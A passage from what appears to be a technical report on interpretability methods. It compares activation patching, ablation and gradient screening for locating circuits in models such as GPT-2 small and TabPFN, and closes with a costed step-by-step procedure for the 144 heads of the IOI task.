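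Tests of the whole circuit provide better evidence. With the other ten heads zeroed, the six heads ranked a random top-quark jet above a random background jet 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the full network. But 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well, so the circuit is better than most sets of its size but is not the only good one. When Rai and Ganguly built the circuit one head at a time, adding the relay L1H3 fifth raised this rate from 90.9% to 94.7%, a larger gain than those from the heads added just before it. This fits their view that L1H3 relies on other heads, although a fair test would also add it earlier in the sequence.

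### Labelling edges with noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues, who label edges AND, OR or ADDER by whether noising, denoising or both find them, also adapt three existing search methods to build a single circuit from both directions:

- For ACDC, they add the increase in KL divergence in the clean run to the increase in the corrupted run and compare the sum with the threshold.
- For edge attribution patching, they add the estimates from the clean and corrupted gradients.
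- For Edge Pruning, they train one set of masks in each direction and average the two, because the gradients of the two objectives can conflict if both are trained together.

Each adapted search takes at most about twice as much computation as the original. To test the circuits, Chen and colleagues removed them from GPT-2 small and measured how well the rest of the model did the IOI task. Lower accuracy means the circuit contained more of what the model relies on. The table shows the results for circuits of 1,000 edges.

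| Search method | Accuracy after removing the noising circuit | After removing the denoising circuit | After removing the combined circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Denoising alone accounts for most of the improvement, but the denoising circuits were less faithful when run by themselves. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones.

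A circuit that works alone needs both inputs of an AND but only one input of an OR, while a circuit whose removal breaks the model needs only one input of the AND but both inputs of the OR. In the five-component network, A, B and C are enough to keep the output at 3, and corrupting A, C and D is enough to lower it to 1, its value in the corrupted run. A combined map has to contain A, B, C and D to meet both requirements.

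The labels are less reliable when they come from ACDC or Edge Pruning, which often keep one edge of a structure that the chosen direction (noising or denoising) should miss. Suppose A and B form an AND, and C and D form an OR. If ACDC tests C before D during noising, it returns A, B and D. If it tests A before B during denoising, it returns B, C and D. The labelling rule then wrongly calls B and D ADDER components because they appear in both results. Patching each component separately, or using gradients from both runs, labels all four correctly.

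Chen and colleagues acknowledge that networks may contain other structures, such as XOR. If both inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, changing one input in either run raises the output from 0 to 1, so the rule would label them ADDER. Recording the sign of each change would reveal the difference, because corrupting one input lowers an ADDER's output but raises this XOR's.

### Separating task content from constant contributions

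Other studies pair a swap with a removal. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, a preprint, use this pairing to separate components that carry content specific to the prompt from components that the computation needs whatever the content. They replace a component's activity at the last token, once with its activity on a similar prompt and once with zeros. If Y is the logit difference, the two scores are

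S_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

S_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y)),

where E is the average over prompts and Var(Y) is the variance of the unmodified model's output. They call the method Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, after a family of measures from statistics. The difference δ = S_swap − S_zero is positive if the wrong content does more damage than no content, and negative if removal does more damage.

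The first MLP of GPT-2 small ranks differently depending on the method used. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's top answer is "Yahoo". Swapping in the MLP's activity from another prompt, "Cologne Carnival can be found in", moved "Yahoo" down to 95th place. Across 500 pairs of factual prompts, this MLP had the highest swap score of the model's 24 attention layers and MLPs. It ranked 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct contribution to the output and 13th by the gradient method AtP*. Its swap score was 2.31 times its zero-ablation score.

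Guo and colleagues varied the swapped prompts to find out what content the MLP carries. The MLP's swap score was 0.214 when both the subject and the relation differed (for example, "is a citizen of" instead of "performs"). The score fell to 0.081 when the relation stayed the same, but only to 0.172 when the subject stayed the same. The attention heads in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern. Their score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject stayed the same. The MLP therefore mainly carries the relation, and these later heads mainly carry the subject.

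These roles depend on the task. On IOI, δ was negative for the first MLP and positive for attention layers 9 and 10. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer replaced the first MLP as the most important component for factual prompts.

The replacement-value formula explains what δ measures in a simple additive network. With β, σ² and ᾱ as before (the effect of one unit of a component's strength, and that strength's variance and mean), swapping between randomly drawn prompts gives

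δ = β²(σ² − ᾱ²) / (2 Var(Y)).

So δ is positive when a component's contribution varies a lot compared with its average size. As a cross-check, Guo and colleagues replaced zero ablation with mean ablation, and δ for the first MLP stayed positive at 0.067. But in the additive network, mean ablation has only half the squared effect of random swapping, so δ would be positive for any component that varies. Choosing similar prompts for the swap makes a positive δ less automatic, but the check is still weaker than it seems.

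Guo and colleagues exclude components that score above 1 because such a score can mean that the intervention put the network into an unnatural state. But a large constant contribution also pushes S_zero above 1, even in a perfectly additive network, so the rule can exclude the components whose removal has the largest effect.

*Beyond Importance* also tests the ranking directly. Keeping only the two components ranked highest by the new method and zeroing the other 22 preserved 70.0% of the model's top answers on factual prompts, compared with 57.4% when the two were chosen by their zero-ablation ranking.

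*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* combines patching and ablation with a measure of how concentrated each head's attention is. On the multiplication task, the largest patching effects of heads 0, 1 and 2 were similar, at 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 in standardised units, but their largest ablation effects were 0.015, 0.016 and 0.076. In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 had equally concentrated attention, but only head 2 had a large effect when ablated, so the attention pattern alone would have been a poor guide to which heads the model depends on.

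The study treats the heads numbered 2 as one component, although their ablation and patching effects peak in different layers. Heads with the same number in different layers are normally separate components with their own weights, so the two measurements describe one component only if they come from the same head in the same layer. The sign of each effect also matters, because on a second task some patches with clean activations moved the output further from its clean value, by up to 25.5% of the gap between the two runs.

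### What each pattern of results suggests

The table below is this report's own synthesis of the evidence, and its classification has not been validated. "High" means an effect clearly larger than the variation between samples of prompts, and "low" means an effect close to zero.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noising high, denoising low | The component needs partners that the corrupted run lacks, like A and B | The output measure cannot register the restored signal, for example because neither name appears in the corrupted prompt |
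| Noising low, denoising high | Other components can do the same work, like C and D | The patch damages the wrong answer instead of restoring the right one, or later layers compensate after noising |
| Both low, but high after removing other components | The component is a backup | The removal put the network into an unnatural state, or normalisation amplified everything that remained |
| Ablation high, patching low in both directions | The component's contribution does not vary between the prompts, like E's | The ablated value disrupts later layers because it never occurs naturally |
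| Patching high, ablation low | The component carries different content on the two prompts | The patch combines activities that never occur together |
| Gradient estimate and exact patching disagree | The output responds nonlinearly between the two activities | The two measurements use different directions, replacement values or ways of averaging over prompts |

Most of the alternative explanations suggest a further experiment. If zero ablation has a large effect but mean ablation has none, the component may contribute a constant amount, or the zeros may have disrupted the network. Adding the mean activation back in several steps can help distinguish the two, because a constant additive contribution should change the output steadily. If noising has a large effect and denoising a small one, the researcher can repeat the test with a corrupted prompt that contains both candidate answers.

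### A worked procedure for 144 heads

The IOI task in GPT-2 small is a useful example for a complete procedure because earlier studies have measured the results of several steps. The compute figures below are in forward passes per pair of prompts.

The researcher first fixes the behaviour, the output measure and the prompt pairs, and sets some prompts aside for the final test. Here the measure is the logit difference, and each corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. Making these choices in advance prevents them from depending on which map looks best.

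The researcher next screens the heads using gradients from both the clean and the corrupted run. In a model with 144 heads, it is practical to patch every head exactly, so the screen is only needed to show where the output responds nonlinearly. In a model with 5,120 heads, patching every head in both directions would take 10,240 passes. Testing the 500 highest-scoring heads and 100 others chosen at random would take 1,200. The random heads show how much the screen may have missed. If none of them has a large effect, the researcher can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the rejected heads do, which could still be almost 140 heads.

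The researcher then noises, denoises and zero-ablates each head. In measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the name mover L9H9 shows the pattern for redundancy, and the S-inhibition head L8H6 shows the pattern for needing partners. Repeating the test with the two names swapped would help show whether the output measure caused L8H6's low denoising effect.

To look for backups, the researcher removes the leading group, here the three name movers, and tests the other 141 heads again, as in conditional co-ablation. If the replacement values are the same as in the noising sweep, the earlier single-head effects can serve as the baseline. In the published measurements, L10H2 and L11H2 stand out at this step. The test finds backups only for the removed group, so another group, such as the induction heads, needs a separate sweep.

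Measuring stability takes no further passes if the researcher has saved every head's effect on every prompt pair. Resampling the saved effects shows how much each average could vary. Nikankin and colleagues use the interval

μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a score across τ resampled datasets. But σ already estimates the uncertainty of the score. Dividing it by √τ makes the interval shrink as the researcher adds resamples, even though the data stay the same, so μ ± 1.96σ is a safer choice. Their CMD results are also a reason to mark unstable components on the map instead of deleting them.

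Finally, the researcher predicts the effects of joint ablations that were not used to build the map, then runs them on the prompts set aside. The most useful joint ablations are those for which different rules predict different effects. For L8H6 and the induction head L5H5, adding the separate noising effects predicts a drop of 2.30. Treating the heads as a strict AND predicts about 1.2, since losing one would make the other useless. The interaction of −0.503 that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured implies a drop of about 1.79, which is between the two predictions, so the map should record the size of this pair's interaction as well as a label.

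| Step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean and corrupted runs, with two backward passes for the screen | 2 |
| Noising and denoising each head | 288 |
| Zero-ablating each head | 144 |
| Removing the name movers, alone and with each other head | 142 |
| Resampling the saved effects | 0 |
| Testing 50 joint ablations | 50 |
| **Total** | **626** |

Ablating every pair of heads would take 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 passes, about 16 times as many. This would find any two heads that can replace each other, but not groups of three. Testing all sets of three would take 487,344 passes. The same model has 32,491 edges, which form about 528 million pairs.

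Testing every pair among only the 26 leading heads takes less compute (325 passes), but it finds a redundant pair only if the earlier steps put both heads on the list.
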